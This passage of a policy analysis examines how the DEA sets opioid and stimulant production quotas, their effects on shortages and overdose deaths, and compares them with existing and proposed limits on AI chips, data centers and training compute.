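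The calculation as DEA describes it has a serious flaw, because step 4 applies the percentage from step 2 to sales of the drug, although that percentage is a share of all residents, most of whom take no opioids. Suppose a town has 1,000 residents, 50 of them take oxycodone, and 5 of those patients have a red flag. If the town buys 1,000 grams a year, DEA would count 0.5 percent of it, or 5 grams, as diverted. But the flagged patients are 10 percent of those who take the drug, so they receive 100 grams if they use an average amount, and more if their doses are very high.

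The states had also sent DEA the quantity of each drug dispensed on flagged prescriptions, so it could have added up those quantities instead of working from a count of patients.

Another error may push the estimate the other way. DEA wrote that its sample covered 112.35 million people, about 34 percent of the US population. But the 31 states and three territories on its list have well over 170 million residents. The list includes Texas, Pennsylvania, Ohio and Michigan, but not California, Florida, New York or West Virginia. Some of the listed states and territories may have sent incomplete data. If DEA divided the flagged patients from all of them by the smaller population, its percentage was at least one and a half times what it should have been.

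The SUPPORT Act requires DEA to consider overdose deaths, but it is also hard to see where they enter the calculation. DEA wrote in the proposal that it had "inadvertently delayed" requesting data from the CDC. In the final order for 2026, DEA said its estimate took overdose deaths into account, but it left the published figures unchanged.

Patients and other commenters objected to the red flags themselves. Someone may have three prescribers in 90 days because a doctor retired or because several specialists are treating different conditions. People who lose their health insurance pay cash. DEA replied that, in its experience, very few legitimate prescriptions would meet any of the criteria, but it gave no figures. Its proposal had been more careful, saying that DEA would have to investigate further before concluding that anyone had diverted the drugs.

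The red flags probably catch many legitimate patients, and they miss anyone who gets too many pills from one doctor and pays through insurance. Because of the population problem, DEA's estimate is probably far below the amount dispensed on flagged prescriptions. These errors partly offset each other, but DEA has published nothing that shows by how much, so the final figure is a poor measure of how much oxycodone people divert.

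### Whether the quota led or followed prescribing

If the quota cuts reduced prescribing, the quota should have fallen before prescribing did. The table compares changes in the oxycodone quota with the available measures of use.

| Change in the oxycodone quota | Change in use |
|---|---|
| 2011 to 2015: up 44% | 2011 to 2015: oxycodone bought nationally, down 16% |
| 2012 to 2018: down 9% | 2012 to 2018: oxycodone pills dispensed in West Virginia, down about 43% |
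| 2025 to 2026: down 6% | 2023 to 2024: medical use of seven opioids, down 10.6% on average |

Use fell before the quota did, though the measures differ and West Virginia isn't typical of the country. National purchases of oxycodone peaked in 2011, six years before DEA's first large cut. The quota was still far above purchases when DEA began to lower it, so the early cuts can explain little of the decline in prescribing.

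States had more direct ways to reduce prescribing, which didn't depend on the national quota. West Virginia published guidance for prescribers in early 2016. It later required doctors who treated Medicaid patients or public employees to follow the CDC's opioid guidelines, and in 2018 it limited prescriptions for short-term pain to between three and seven days. The Attorney General's office credits wider use of the state's prescription database with an 85 percent reduction in doctor shopping between 2014 and 2017, although the office has an interest in praising its own policies.

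The answer is less clear after about 2020, because the quota had come much closer to actual use. The proposed 2020 quota was only 24 percent above what the country had bought in 2015, and it also had to cover exports and stocks. The 2026 quota is 14 percent below 2015 purchases, so it can be enough only if use has fallen since then. A tight quota could have caused some of that fall.

Anson argues that this has happened. The DEA measures "medical usage", which falls when patients can't get a drug, even if they need it as much as before. Anson notes that Teva stopped making immediate-release oxycodone in 2023 and that Endo has discontinued several strengths of Percocet, which combines oxycodone with acetaminophen.

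But these examples don't show that the quota was to blame. Anson also writes that some generic manufacturers left the market because profits were low and they feared lawsuits. Distributors also limit how much pharmacies can order. Commenters told DEA that distributors had tightened these limits after the national opioid settlements, so a pharmacy could run out even if manufacturers had unused quota.

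The best test would be whether manufacturers asked for more oxycodone than DEA allowed and had customers waiting for it. DEA doesn't publish individual companies' requests, so outsiders can't check. The drop in requests to develop new oxycodone products suggests weaker interest from companies, but it doesn't show how much oxycodone they wanted for existing products.

The 2026 quotas for the other opioids give little sign that DEA was cutting ahead of demand. DEA reported that medical use of seven opioids had fallen by an average of 10.6 percent in 2024, and it expected further declines. Yet it cut the hydrocodone quota by only half a percent and the fentanyl quota by almost nothing. If use of those two drugs fell at close to the average rate, their quotas became looser relative to use.

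### The 2026 and 2027 quotas

The SUPPORT Act gave DEA until December 1, 2025 to set manufacturers' quotas for 2026, but DEA published its order on the national quotas 35 days later. It blamed the short comment period partly on the government shutdown that autumn.

Despite the thousands of comments, DEA kept the proposed quotas for all five opioids covered by the SUPPORT Act, including the 6 percent cut to oxycodone. Sixty commenters asked for a public hearing. DEA refused, noting that no state had requested one.

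DEA did raise the morphine quota. It had proposed 20,690 kilograms, slightly less than in 2025, but the final order allowed 23,000, over 10 percent more than in 2025. DEA gave no specific reason. Anson thinks a likely reason is that FDA had recently added morphine tablets and injections to its shortage list.

Injectable products alone can't explain the change. DEA stated in the same order that they use less than 5 percent of the relevant opioid quota. For morphine, that would be at most 1,150 kilograms, half the amount DEA added after the proposal.

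DEA also raised its proposed quota for the stimulant lisdexamfetamine by 22 percent, to 51,291 kilograms. So increases after the comment period, which were common for opioids in the early 2010s, still happen for drugs outside the SUPPORT Act list.

From 2017 to 2026, the oxycodone quota fell by an average of about 7.5 percent a year. Anson puts the total reduction since 2014 at 71 percent for oxycodone and 73 percent for hydrocodone. The hydrocodone figure matches DEA's quotas, but the quota for oxycodone made for sale fell by 66 percent.

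DEA adjusted some of the 2026 quotas again that November. Angell reported changes for certain cannabis-related and psychedelic compounds and a review of the limits on medical marijuana.

By then DEA had also proposed its 2027 quotas, in Federal Register document 2026-22843. Angell (2026) reported in *DEA Boosts Psychedelic Production Quotas For 2027* that the agency planned a separate proposal for marijuana, which the Trump administration was moving to a less restrictive schedule. DEA must estimate diversion again for the five opioids in the SUPPORT Act before it can set the 2027 quotas.

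## What tighter supply did to patients and to overdose deaths

Patients can go without a medicine even in a year when companies make less of it than the national quota allows, because DEA also limits each company. A company whose factory has shut down cannot easily transfer its share to one that is still running. In *Bound by Quota*, a Brookings Institution paper, Wosińska and Graham (2026) blame these company-level limits for much of the recent difficulty in supplying hospital opioids and stimulants.

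### Quota at the wrong factory

Suppose two companies each hold 50 units of a national quota of 100, and patients need 90. One company makes 20 units before contamination closes its factory. The other has the equipment to make 70, but its quota limits it to 50. Together they produce 70 units, 20 fewer than patients need, and the closed factory's remaining 30 units of quota expire on December 31.

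DEA has generally concluded that it can't move those 30 units to the working factory until the company with the broken one gives them up. The statute provides for taking back quota only when a company loses its DEA registration, or when DEA lowers the national quota and cuts every company's share in proportion. A law-abiding company with a broken factory has a good reason to keep its quota, since DEA bases future quotas partly on past production and sales.

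DEA could instead give the second company extra quota, but Wosińska and Graham think it is often reluctant to do so while the first company still has quota left. If DEA has already handed out the whole national quota, it must first propose an increase, take comments and publish an order, which can take months. Making a batch of active ingredient then usually takes three or four months, and turning it into tablets or vials can take several more. For injectable drugs, total production time often exceeds six months.

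DEA rarely raises a quota during the year. Wosińska and Graham found that it changed only 20 of the 383 national quotas from 2021 to 2025 after the year had begun. Six of those changes were reductions, including four for essential medicines that had been in shortage since 2017. The rate of changes, about 5 percent, is low partly because DEA's list includes many drugs that hardly anyone makes. In 2026, 30 of the 78 Schedule II quotas are for 150 grams or less. Excluding a similar share of the 383 would raise the rate to between 8 and 9 percent.

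The effects can last into later years, because a quota based on past sales would start from the 70 units sold rather than the 90 that patients needed. A shortage can also spread when doctors move patients to a similar drug, because DEA set that drug's quota on the assumption that demand would be stable.

### Injectable opioids

Hospitals use injectable morphine, hydromorphone and fentanyl in surgery, childbirth and end-of-life care, and all three have been in shortage since 2017. Wosinska cites a recent survey in which 79 percent of hospital pharmacy executives said the shortages had forced meaningful changes to patient care. More than half of the clinicians surveyed reported avoidable harm to patients, and one in five reported medication errors or near misses, mainly because staff were using unfamiliar substitutes or converting doses. These figures are the respondents' own judgments and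 cover shortages from any cause. Some of the shortages would have happened without quotas, because factories that make sterile injections often have quality problems.

The national quotas do not hold production back. DEA said in January 2026 that injections use under 5 percent of each quota, so companies could double their production of injections and still use less than a tenth.

Wosinska accepts this point and blames the company-level quotas and inventory limits. The point also weakens the case hospital groups made against the national cuts. Premier (2025), which buys supplies for hospitals, warned DEA that lower quotas for drugs such as fentanyl could worsen the injectable shortages. DEA was proposing to cut the fentanyl quota by about 0.01 percent, which is very unlikely to have stopped anyone from making injections.

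How DEA releases quota to companies has mattered more. In 2024 it began issuing procurement quotas every three months, although manufacturers had warned that this would make planning "extremely difficult if not untenable". Many came late, and DEA dropped the system within a few months because the system was threatening the supply of morphine. Makers of injections are now supposed to receive their quotas for the whole year at once, while makers of most other Schedule II products get theirs in two installments.

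In January, DEA called its 2026 opioid quotas sufficient for all legitimate needs. Later in the year it raised the hydromorphone quota under the part of the law that deals with drug shortages, according to PolicyRisk's *DEA Boosts Amphetamine Quotas*. The increase suggests that DEA's January estimate for hydromorphone was too low. It doesn't contradict the 5 percent figure, because it covers tablets as well as injections.

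### Stimulants since 2022

The shortage of Adderall, an amphetamine medicine for ADHD, began in October 2022, after manufacturing problems at one important factory and a steady rise in prescribing. Doctors moved patients to methylphenidate and lisdexamfetamine, which then ran short too. Wosinska cites a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) survey in which more than seven in ten adults taking stimulants for ADHD in 2023 had difficulty filling their prescriptions. Brookings' *Bound by quota* (2026), a shorter version of the paper, points out that the people who get a scarce drug are often those who can call or drive to the most pharmacies, whether or not they need it most.

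DEA and FDA responded that manufacturers had used only about 70 percent of the amphetamine quota in 2022. The quota could still have caused the shortage, because companies also use 70 percent of the quota in the example of the two factories, where patients are 20 units short. Company-level figures could settle the question, but DEA keeps them confidential.

Wosinska also argues that the national ceiling for stimulants is itself below what patients need. The 70 percent figure is evidence against this for 2022. The argument is stronger for later years, because the shortage continued while the ceiling for one of the main ingredients stayed the same. Filter's *DEA Raises Adderall Production Quotas for the First Time* reports that DEA first raised the quota for d-amphetamine, the main ingredient in Adderall, in October 2025, three years after the shortage began. The increase was 25 percent, from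 21.2 to 26.5 tonnes. DEA denied that demand had exceeded the old quota and said companies needed the extra to develop new products.

The order took effect on October 2, about 90 days before the quota year ended, barely enough time to make one batch of the active ingredient. But DEA kept the 2026 quota at almost the same level, so companies could use the higher limit from January. Late in 2026 it raised the quotas for amphetamine and methylphenidate again, in a notice that also covered hydromorphone.

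Vyvanse, the brand-name version of lisdexamfetamine, lost its market exclusivity in August 2023. A widely used brand normally loses 75 to 85 percent of its volume within six months of generic competition, but Vyvanse's sales fell only modestly. Wosińska and Graham infer that DEA must have given quota to the brand and not to its new competitors. That is plausible, though the generic companies may also have had trouble starting production.

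DEA's inventory rules made it harder for companies with growing sales to build up stock, because they tie a company's permitted stock to its average sales over two years. Companies with procurement quotas may hold up to 35 percent of that average. A company that sold nothing last year and expects to sell 100 units this year may hold 17.5 units, while an established company with steady sales of 100 may hold 35. The limit counts raw powder and half-finished tablets as well as finished medicine.

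### Oxycodone and hydrocodone tablets

Thousands of people asked DEA not to cut the 2026 opioid quotas, and many described going from pharmacy to pharmacy to fill a prescription. DEA answered that FDA's shortage list showed no national shortage of oxycodone or hydrocodone products. Anson (2025) pointed out in *‘Stop This Insanity’* that the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists did list oxycodone as short. Both lists can be right, because FDA considers whether national supply meets demand, while the society also counts problems with particular products that affect pharmacies' work.

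Distributors set their own limits on pharmacies, separate from the quota, so a larger quota might not help a patient whose pharmacy has reached its limit. But DEA is partly responsible for those limits too. In response to opioid enforcement, wholesalers adopted systems that flag or block unusual orders, and DEA is one of the main enforcers. The systems do help in a shortage by making it hard for hospitals to stockpile at the first sign of trouble.

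DEA suggested that patients facing a delay ask their pharmacy to transfer an electronic prescription to another pharmacy, if state law allows it. This helps only if the patient can find one that has the drug.

There is good evidence that some patients can't get these tablets, but much weaker evidence that the national quota is the reason.

### Whether people turn to illegal opioids

Several people who wrote to DEA feared that pain patients would turn to illegal fentanyl. They also believed that overdose deaths were still rising, but this was out of date. The CDC estimated that overdose deaths from all drugs fell by 26.9 percent in 2024, to 80,391, according to the American Hospital Association. DEA replied that its quota rules reduce deaths from misused medicines, but it did not estimate how many deaths they prevent.

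No study seems to isolate the effect of opioid quotas on overdose deaths. Such a study would be hard to do because a national quota applies to every state at once, which leaves no unaffected states for comparison, and because the oxycodone quota was for years too high to restrict much. The best evidence comes from other sudden restrictions.

In August 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was much harder to crush and inject. Patients who swallowed the tablets as prescribed could still get them, but people who had been crushing them lost their supply almost at once. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, found that heroin deaths rose much faster after 2010 in states where OxyContin misuse had been common than in states where it had been rare. They estimated that the change in the tablets could account for up to 80 percent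 of the threefold rise in heroin deaths that followed.

In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) looked for the month in which each trend changed direction. They found that opioid use stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began to climb in September. The rise in deaths was larger in places where both heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get. They estimated that every death the new tablets prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

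Both studies rely on the assumption that nothing else changed in the same places at the same time. Heroin suppliers were expanding in those years for their own reasons, so the 80 percent figure is best read as an upper limit. Still, two different methods gave similar answers. Powell and Pacula later followed the states for longer and found that states where misuse had initially been more common also had larger increases in deaths from illegal fentanyl.

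The production quota did not cause this move to heroin, because it was well above oxycodone sales at the time.

McKenna (2025), of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, wrote in *R Street Comments on the Reagan-Udall Foundation for the FDA's Public Meeting* that moving hydrocodone to Schedule II in 2014 contributed to a rise in illicit opioid use. The study McKenna cites, by Martin and colleagues (2018) in the *British Medical Journal*, tracked only drug sales on hidden online markets. By July 2016, prescription opioids made up 13.7 percent of US drug sales there, compared with the 6.7 percent predicted from the earlier trend. Sales of heroin and other illegal opioids did not change significantly. Some people evidently replaced pharmacy pills with pills bought online, which may be counterfeit, but the study did not count users or deaths.

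Florida's action against pill mills had a better result. In 2010 and 2011 the state required pain clinics to register, police raided many of them, and a new law stopped most doctors from selling opioids directly to patients. *Opioid Overdose Deaths and Florida's Crackdown on Pill Mills* (Kennedy-Hendricks et al., 2016) compared Florida's death rates from 2003 to 2012 with those of North Carolina, which took no similar action. It estimated that Florida had prevented 1,029 deaths from prescription opioids over 34 months, and found no rise in heroin deaths large enough to cancel the gain.

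That estimate uses only one comparison state, and the data stop before illegal fentanyl spread through the eastern United States. Many of the pills sold in Florida went to users in other states, whose deaths the study would have missed. Even so, closing the clinics cut off new users as well as existing ones and left ordinary pharmacies open to patients with pain. The new OxyContin tablets, by contrast, mainly affected people who were already misusing the drug.

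### A cap before or after people are dependent

Whether a restriction saves lives among people who already misuse a drug depends on how many of them switch to something worse. Suppose everyone who loses access to diverted pills either stops using opioids or moves to illegal ones, and that those who stop no longer risk an overdose. The restriction lowers deaths only if

**share who switch < yearly death rate on pills ÷ yearly death rate on illegal opioids**

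If, to use invented rates, 0.5 percent of pill users and 2 percent of heroin users die each year, restricting pills saves lives as long as fewer than a quarter of pill users switch to heroin. If fentanyl raises the heroin death rate to 5 percent, that limit falls to a tenth. A cut that might have saved lives in 2005 could therefore increase deaths in 2020, because the illegal supply had become much more dangerous.

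People who have never become dependent on opioids are less likely to look for a replacement when supply tightens. The best evidence on restricting supply early comes from five states, including California, New York and Texas. These states required doctors to prescribe drugs like oxycodone on triplicate forms, with one copy for the state. Purdue expected the forms to discourage doctors from prescribing OxyContin, so it marketed the drug less there when it launched it in 1996. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans, Lieber and Powell, 2022) found that these states received less than half as much OxyContin per person as other states in the following years.

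Before 1996, overdose death rates were higher in the five states than elsewhere. They then grew much more slowly than elsewhere, and the difference persisted for two decades, even though most of the five states had stopped using the paper forms by the mid-2000s. The study implies that the other states would have had about a third fewer overdose deaths through 2017 if OxyContin had been introduced there as it was in the five states.

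The forms were not a production cap, and the five states may have differed from the rest in other ways. A national quota would have been cruder, because it could not have discouraged the marketing of one drug or singled out particular prescriptions. But given the result, a binding limit on oxycodone in the late 1990s would likely have saved lives, probably many, though some patients would have gone without a drug that helped them.

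A binding cap imposed after 2010 would have been much less likely to do the same. By then several million people were misusing prescription opioids, and heroin was easy to find in much of the country. DEA made its first large cut seven years into that period. Most of that cut only removed permission to produce opioids that manufacturers weren't using, so it probably did little good or harm to people who were already dependent.

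### Proposals to change the quotas

Wosińska and Graham want DEA to include a reserve in each national quota and release it quickly in a shortage. DEA's 25 percent buffer from 2013 to 2016 had a similar purpose, but it raised opioid limits that were already well above sales. DEA could avoid repeating this by holding the reserve until a shortage begins. But a reserve of quota is only permission to produce, so patients would still wait months for the medicine. For injectable opioids, where the national quota has plenty of room, larger stocks at the companies would help more. Wosińska and Graham also recommend these, especially for essential medicines, though larger stocks would give thieves more to steal.

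They would also let companies carry unused quota into the next year, so that a breakdown in November would delay production instead of canceling it. But unused quota could accumulate. If companies used 70 of their 100 units every year and kept the rest, they could make 130 in the second year, 160 in the third and 190 in the fourth, and the cap would soon restrict nothing. DEA would have to limit how much each company could carry over.

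Carrying quota over also leaves it with the company that couldn't use it. Wosinska, writing alone in September 2026, proposed that Congress let the regulator take back quota that a company demonstrably can't use and give it to another, without reducing the first company's future share. Companies would no doubt argue over what counts as unusable, since a manufacturer that hopes to reopen in October won't want to surrender its quota in July.

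Another proposal is to end procurement quotas, which DEA created by regulation. Together with the manufacturing quotas, they require DEA to make about 4,000 decisions a year, and each one can come late or fail to match the next stage of production. In May 2026 DEA proposed splitting several types of company quota into domestic and export versions. Wosińska and Graham objected in a letter published by Brookings (2026) that DEA could get the same information from a reporting requirement, without making each category a separate limit.

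Without procurement quotas, DEA would lose its main control over how much of an ingredient each tablet or injection maker can obtain. The national total would still apply, but one buyer could take most of the supply. Ending procurement quotas would also make it harder to carry out Wosinska's later idea that the regulator should assign quota to the versions of a drug that patients most need, such as an injection instead of a skin patch. Companies that buy the ingredient and make only the finished medicine have no other quota, so the regulator would need a very similar replacement.

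All of the Brookings papers favor acting on prescribing and dispensing, where most diversion happens. Florida is the strongest example in their favor. Their most specific request is for DEA to finish a rule on suspicious drug orders, which it proposed in November 2020 and had expected to complete in 2022. Patients may not welcome the rule, because distributors' systems for spotting such orders are already one reason pharmacies run out. A clearer rule could stop needless refusals or lead cautious distributors to refuse more orders. Targeting prescribers also does not remove the risk of substitution. McKenna points out that patients who suddenly lose their opioids may face withdrawal as well as pain, and that some will look for an illegal supply.

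Wosinska's largest proposal is to move quota-setting to FDA and leave enforcement with DEA. FDA inspects the factories and knows which are unreliable, so it could give more quota to those likely to keep running. President Kennedy's advisory commission on drug abuse recommended much the same division in 1963, and Canada and the United Kingdom make their health authorities mainly responsible for medical supplies of these drugs.

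The objection is that FDA might allow too much supply. It is already held responsible for shortages, so it would face the same lopsided blame that may have pushed DEA's quotas up. Wosinska expects that FDA would also come under pressure over misuse, and would respond by putting conditions on prescribing instead of cutting supply. That might happen, but nothing in the proposal would require FDA to turn down a company whose sales were growing for the wrong reasons.

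Wosinska would also repeal the SUPPORT Act's subtraction for diversion, arguing that an estimate of medical need already excludes diverted drugs. But FDA's estimates start from past dispensing, including fraudulent prescriptions, so they do include some diverted drugs. Wosinska's argument would hold if FDA instead estimated need from the number of patients and their conditions. McKenna has a better argument against automatic subtraction, at least for methadone, which is not among the five drugs in the Act. Much of the diverted methadone goes to people with an opioid addiction who can't get to a treatment clinic, and methadone treatment can reduce the risk of overdose by as much as 80 percent.

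## Limits on AI computing that have been set or proposed

No country sets a yearly limit on total AI use, or on all AI computing within its borders, the way the DEA does for oxycodone production. Governments have instead limited exports of AI chips and the building of data centers. Some proposals from 2025 and 2026 would cap the computing that companies use to train models or to develop better ones. Others would slow AI down without limiting computing.

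### What a cap could apply to

AI companies use "compute" to mean both the computing work behind a model and the hardware capacity to do it. A government could limit compute at several points, but each limit would leave companies some other way to grow.

| Limit on | Measured in | What companies could still do |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | Operations (single calculations) | Carry out any number of smaller runs and serve any number of users |
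| Chips held by a company or country | Number of chips, or their combined speed | Rent chips that someone else holds |
| Total capacity | Combined speed of all AI chips | Get more from each chip with better software |
| Data center electricity | Megawatts | Install chips that do more work per watt |
| Use | Chip-hours, or words processed | Switch to models that do more with each hour or word |

A drug quota limits what companies make in one year. The nearest equivalent for AI computing would be a limit on the chip-hours used in a year. Limiting chip sales has a different effect because chips last for years. If a country may import 100,000 chips a year and each runs for five years, it could have 500,000 running by the fifth year without any rise in the limit. Capacity grows even faster if the limit counts chips rather than their combined speed, since newer chips are faster.

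Many of the numbers in AI laws are thresholds that trigger duties, not caps on computing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety information and report serious incidents, but it doesn't limit how many operations they use. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties.

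A threshold can also trigger a license requirement, which lets officials refuse. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that controls exports, set such a threshold in November 2026 for data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The aim, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), was to stop companies from getting around the limits on chip shipments by using chips in third countries.

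The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. TPP is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a TPP of 15,832, so about 758 of them reach the threshold. The rule adds together the TPP of data centers that work as one, which makes it harder to avoid the requirement by splitting a cluster between two buildings. A data center may exceed the threshold if it has a license, and may grow without limit if it serves no such customers.

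### Chip allocations for most of the world

The Biden administration came closest to a system of national AI quotas in January 2025, a week before it left office. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, controlled who could import advanced chips and how many. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, pointed out that the rule also covered where buyers could use the chips and how they had to secure them.

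The rule put no national limit on 18 close allies and kept a near-ban on China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes. Most other countries each got an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. A country that signed a security agreement with the United States could get twice as much. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count toward the allocation.

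The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains these limits as a way to reduce the risks from "the unchecked proliferation of the most advanced AI models and largest clusters". The bureau counted exports against the allocations from January 1, 2025, and planned to publish each country's running total. It declined to set figures for later years because security needs and the industry were changing.

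The national allocations were much looser than they looked because they mostly limited buyers without approval. A company that met the bureau's security standards could get its own allocation in a host country, and its chips no longer counted against the national figure. By the end of 2027, one such company could have held the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in a single country, more than six times the country's basic allocation, and three could have held 960,000.

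Cloud companies from the United States and its close allies could get a broader approval, and their chips did not count either. These companies had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in allied countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. Because those limits were shares of each company's own total, a company that doubled its worldwide capacity could also double what it kept in Malaysia, for example.

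The allocations almost certainly never stopped a sale. Companies did not have to comply until mid-May 2025, and days before then the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster describes protests from the industry and from US allies in the months before. The rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, until November 19, 2026, when the bureau removed most of it.

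The bureau has since gone back to controlling exports license by license. The November 2026 rule requires a license for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US companies in those countries. Officials can refuse an application, but Morrison Foerster mentions no cap on total shipments to any of the five countries.

### The limit on chip sales to China

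In January 2026 the United States adopted a limit that rises with sales. President Trump had announced in December that Nvidia could sell its H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, to approved customers in China. Until then, the bureau's policy was to refuse such exports by default.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials consider each export license application on its merits if the exporter meets certain conditions. One condition caps the total processing performance of a product sent to China and Macau at 50 percent of what US customers have received of the same product. The count runs from the product's US launch to the date of the application.

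If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to US customers, it may send up to 500,000 to China. If it then sells another 200,000 in the US, the limit rises by 100,000 without any decision by the bureau. The limit can't fall, because it counts every US sale since launch rather than resetting each year as a drug quota does.

Each product has its own limit, so exports of AMD's competing MI325X do not count against the limit for Nvidia's H200. But under the bureau's rule, only chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out qualify, which keeps newer models from adding to the total. The H200's 50 percent limit will probably grow slowly as US buyers move to newer chips.

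The bureau wrote that it intended the conditions to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States and to protect the supply of chips to US buyers. Exporters must show that sales to China will not delay any US order. Export law let the bureau issue the rule without first asking for public comments, so it could also change the 50 percent figure without waiting for comments. The US government has a financial interest in these exports because it collects a 25 percent tariff on eligible chips that pass through the United States on their way to China.

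The US approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Ten full allowances would total a million chips. If all of them counted as exports to China, the 50 percent limit would require US customers to have received at least two million H200s.

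US officials seem to have been keen to approve the sales. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, pressed staff to speed them up, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But in July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

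The Chinese government was the main obstacle. It restricted imports of the H200 to make China less dependent on US technology, although Chinese companies wanted more computing power. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

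Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. This number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs, and Kessler's testimony makes large shipments before July unlikely. The count may be too high or may include chips Nvidia had not yet recorded as sold.

The January rule appears to still be in force. It loosened a near-ban, and factors other than the 50 percent limit seem to have kept the trade low so far.

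### Data centers in Singapore and Dublin

Limits on data centers apply to buildings and power connections, so they cover computing for email and video as well as AI. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 but did not order existing ones to shrink. It had little spare land, nearly all its electricity came from natural gas, and data centers were using about 7 percent of the country's electricity by 2020.

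Singapore lifted its pause on new data centers in 2022 and began to award new capacity by competition. Two government agencies, the Economic Development Board and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, offered about 60 megawatts in a pilot round and judged applicants on energy efficiency and value to the economy. In July 2023 they awarded about 80 megawatts, a third more than planned, to Equinix, GDS, Microsoft and a partnership between AirTrunk and ByteDance.

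The amounts then grew. In May 2024 the government announced at least 300 megawatts of further capacity, with more for operators that use green energy. Singapore had about 1,400 megawatts of data centers at the time, so this was an increase of at least 21 percent. In December 2025 the agencies opened a second competition, for at least 200 megawatts.

Singapore's awards resemble drug quotas more than any of the chip limits do. Officials decide how many megawatts the country can accommodate, companies apply for shares, and most applicants get less than they want or nothing. The total covers only new capacity, however, and officials have raised it in steps as they found ways to supply more power. Much of the demand that Singapore turned away went across the border to Johor, Malaysia, where data center construction boomed.

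Ireland restricted new data centers in the Dublin area because its energy regulator was worried about blackouts. In November 2021 the regulator told the grid operators to consider whether a proposed data center was in an area short of power, and whether it could generate its own electricity or cut its use when supplies were tight. EirGrid, which runs the national transmission network, then indicated that it did not expect to connect new data centers in the Dublin area before 2028.

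The Irish policy was in effect a moratorium on new data center connections, and it set no maximum in megawatts. Data centers used 14 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2021 and 22 percent in 2024, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. Companies that already had connection agreements kept building and filling their sites, so the moratorium did little to reduce growth in the first few years.

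In December 2025 Ireland's regulator replaced the earlier approach with conditions for new data centers. Each must have generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that can match its demand. After a grace period of several years, it must also cover at least 80 percent of its yearly electricity use with new renewable power from Ireland. Operators can now add as much capacity as they can power under these conditions, if the local grid can take it. Singapore and Ireland both loosened their limits in exchange for cleaner or more reliable electricity, because power supply had been their main concern from the start.

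### Proposed caps on training runs

The lowest cap among the main proposals is in a draft international agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published in November 2025. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that banned any training run above 10^24 operations. Additional training of an existing model could use no more than 10^23 operations. Companies could do runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations only under monitoring.

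The draft would also require owners of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24. A group with too few chips to be monitored could therefore train a small model in secret but would struggle to break the main limit.

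Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, proposed much higher limits in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would cap training at 10^27 operations and the speed at which a trained system runs at 10^20 operations a second. About 100,000 H100s at full speed would reach the speed cap. A training run at that speed would reach the training cap in about 116 days.

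Aguirre's training cap is 1,000 times as high as MIRI's because the two are meant to prevent different things. MIRI wants to stop development well short of today's largest models until researchers know how to control AI smarter than people. Aguirre wants to allow powerful tools but rule out systems that combine high intelligence, broad skills and the ability to act on their own.

Both proposals set real caps, since a company could not exceed them just by filing a report. But they limit single runs or systems, not the national total of computing. A company could use 10^27 operations in a thousand runs of 10^24 each, and under either proposal it could serve as many customers as its chips allowed. Governments would at least learn from the monitoring MIRI proposes how many chips there were, which they would need to know before they could cap the total.

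### A cap on research compute

A newer proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would let each company use at most 15 percent of its total compute to make its models more capable. Larsen and Dean work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

In their example, a company starts by using 64 percent of its compute for research on more capable models, 19 percent to serve customers and 4 percent for other research. The rest runs safety filters or sits idle. After reallocation, research on more capable models gets about 19 percent, customers get 51 percent and other research gets 11 percent. Capacity for customers would more than double, so this policy could increase total AI use even as it slowed the arrival of stronger models.

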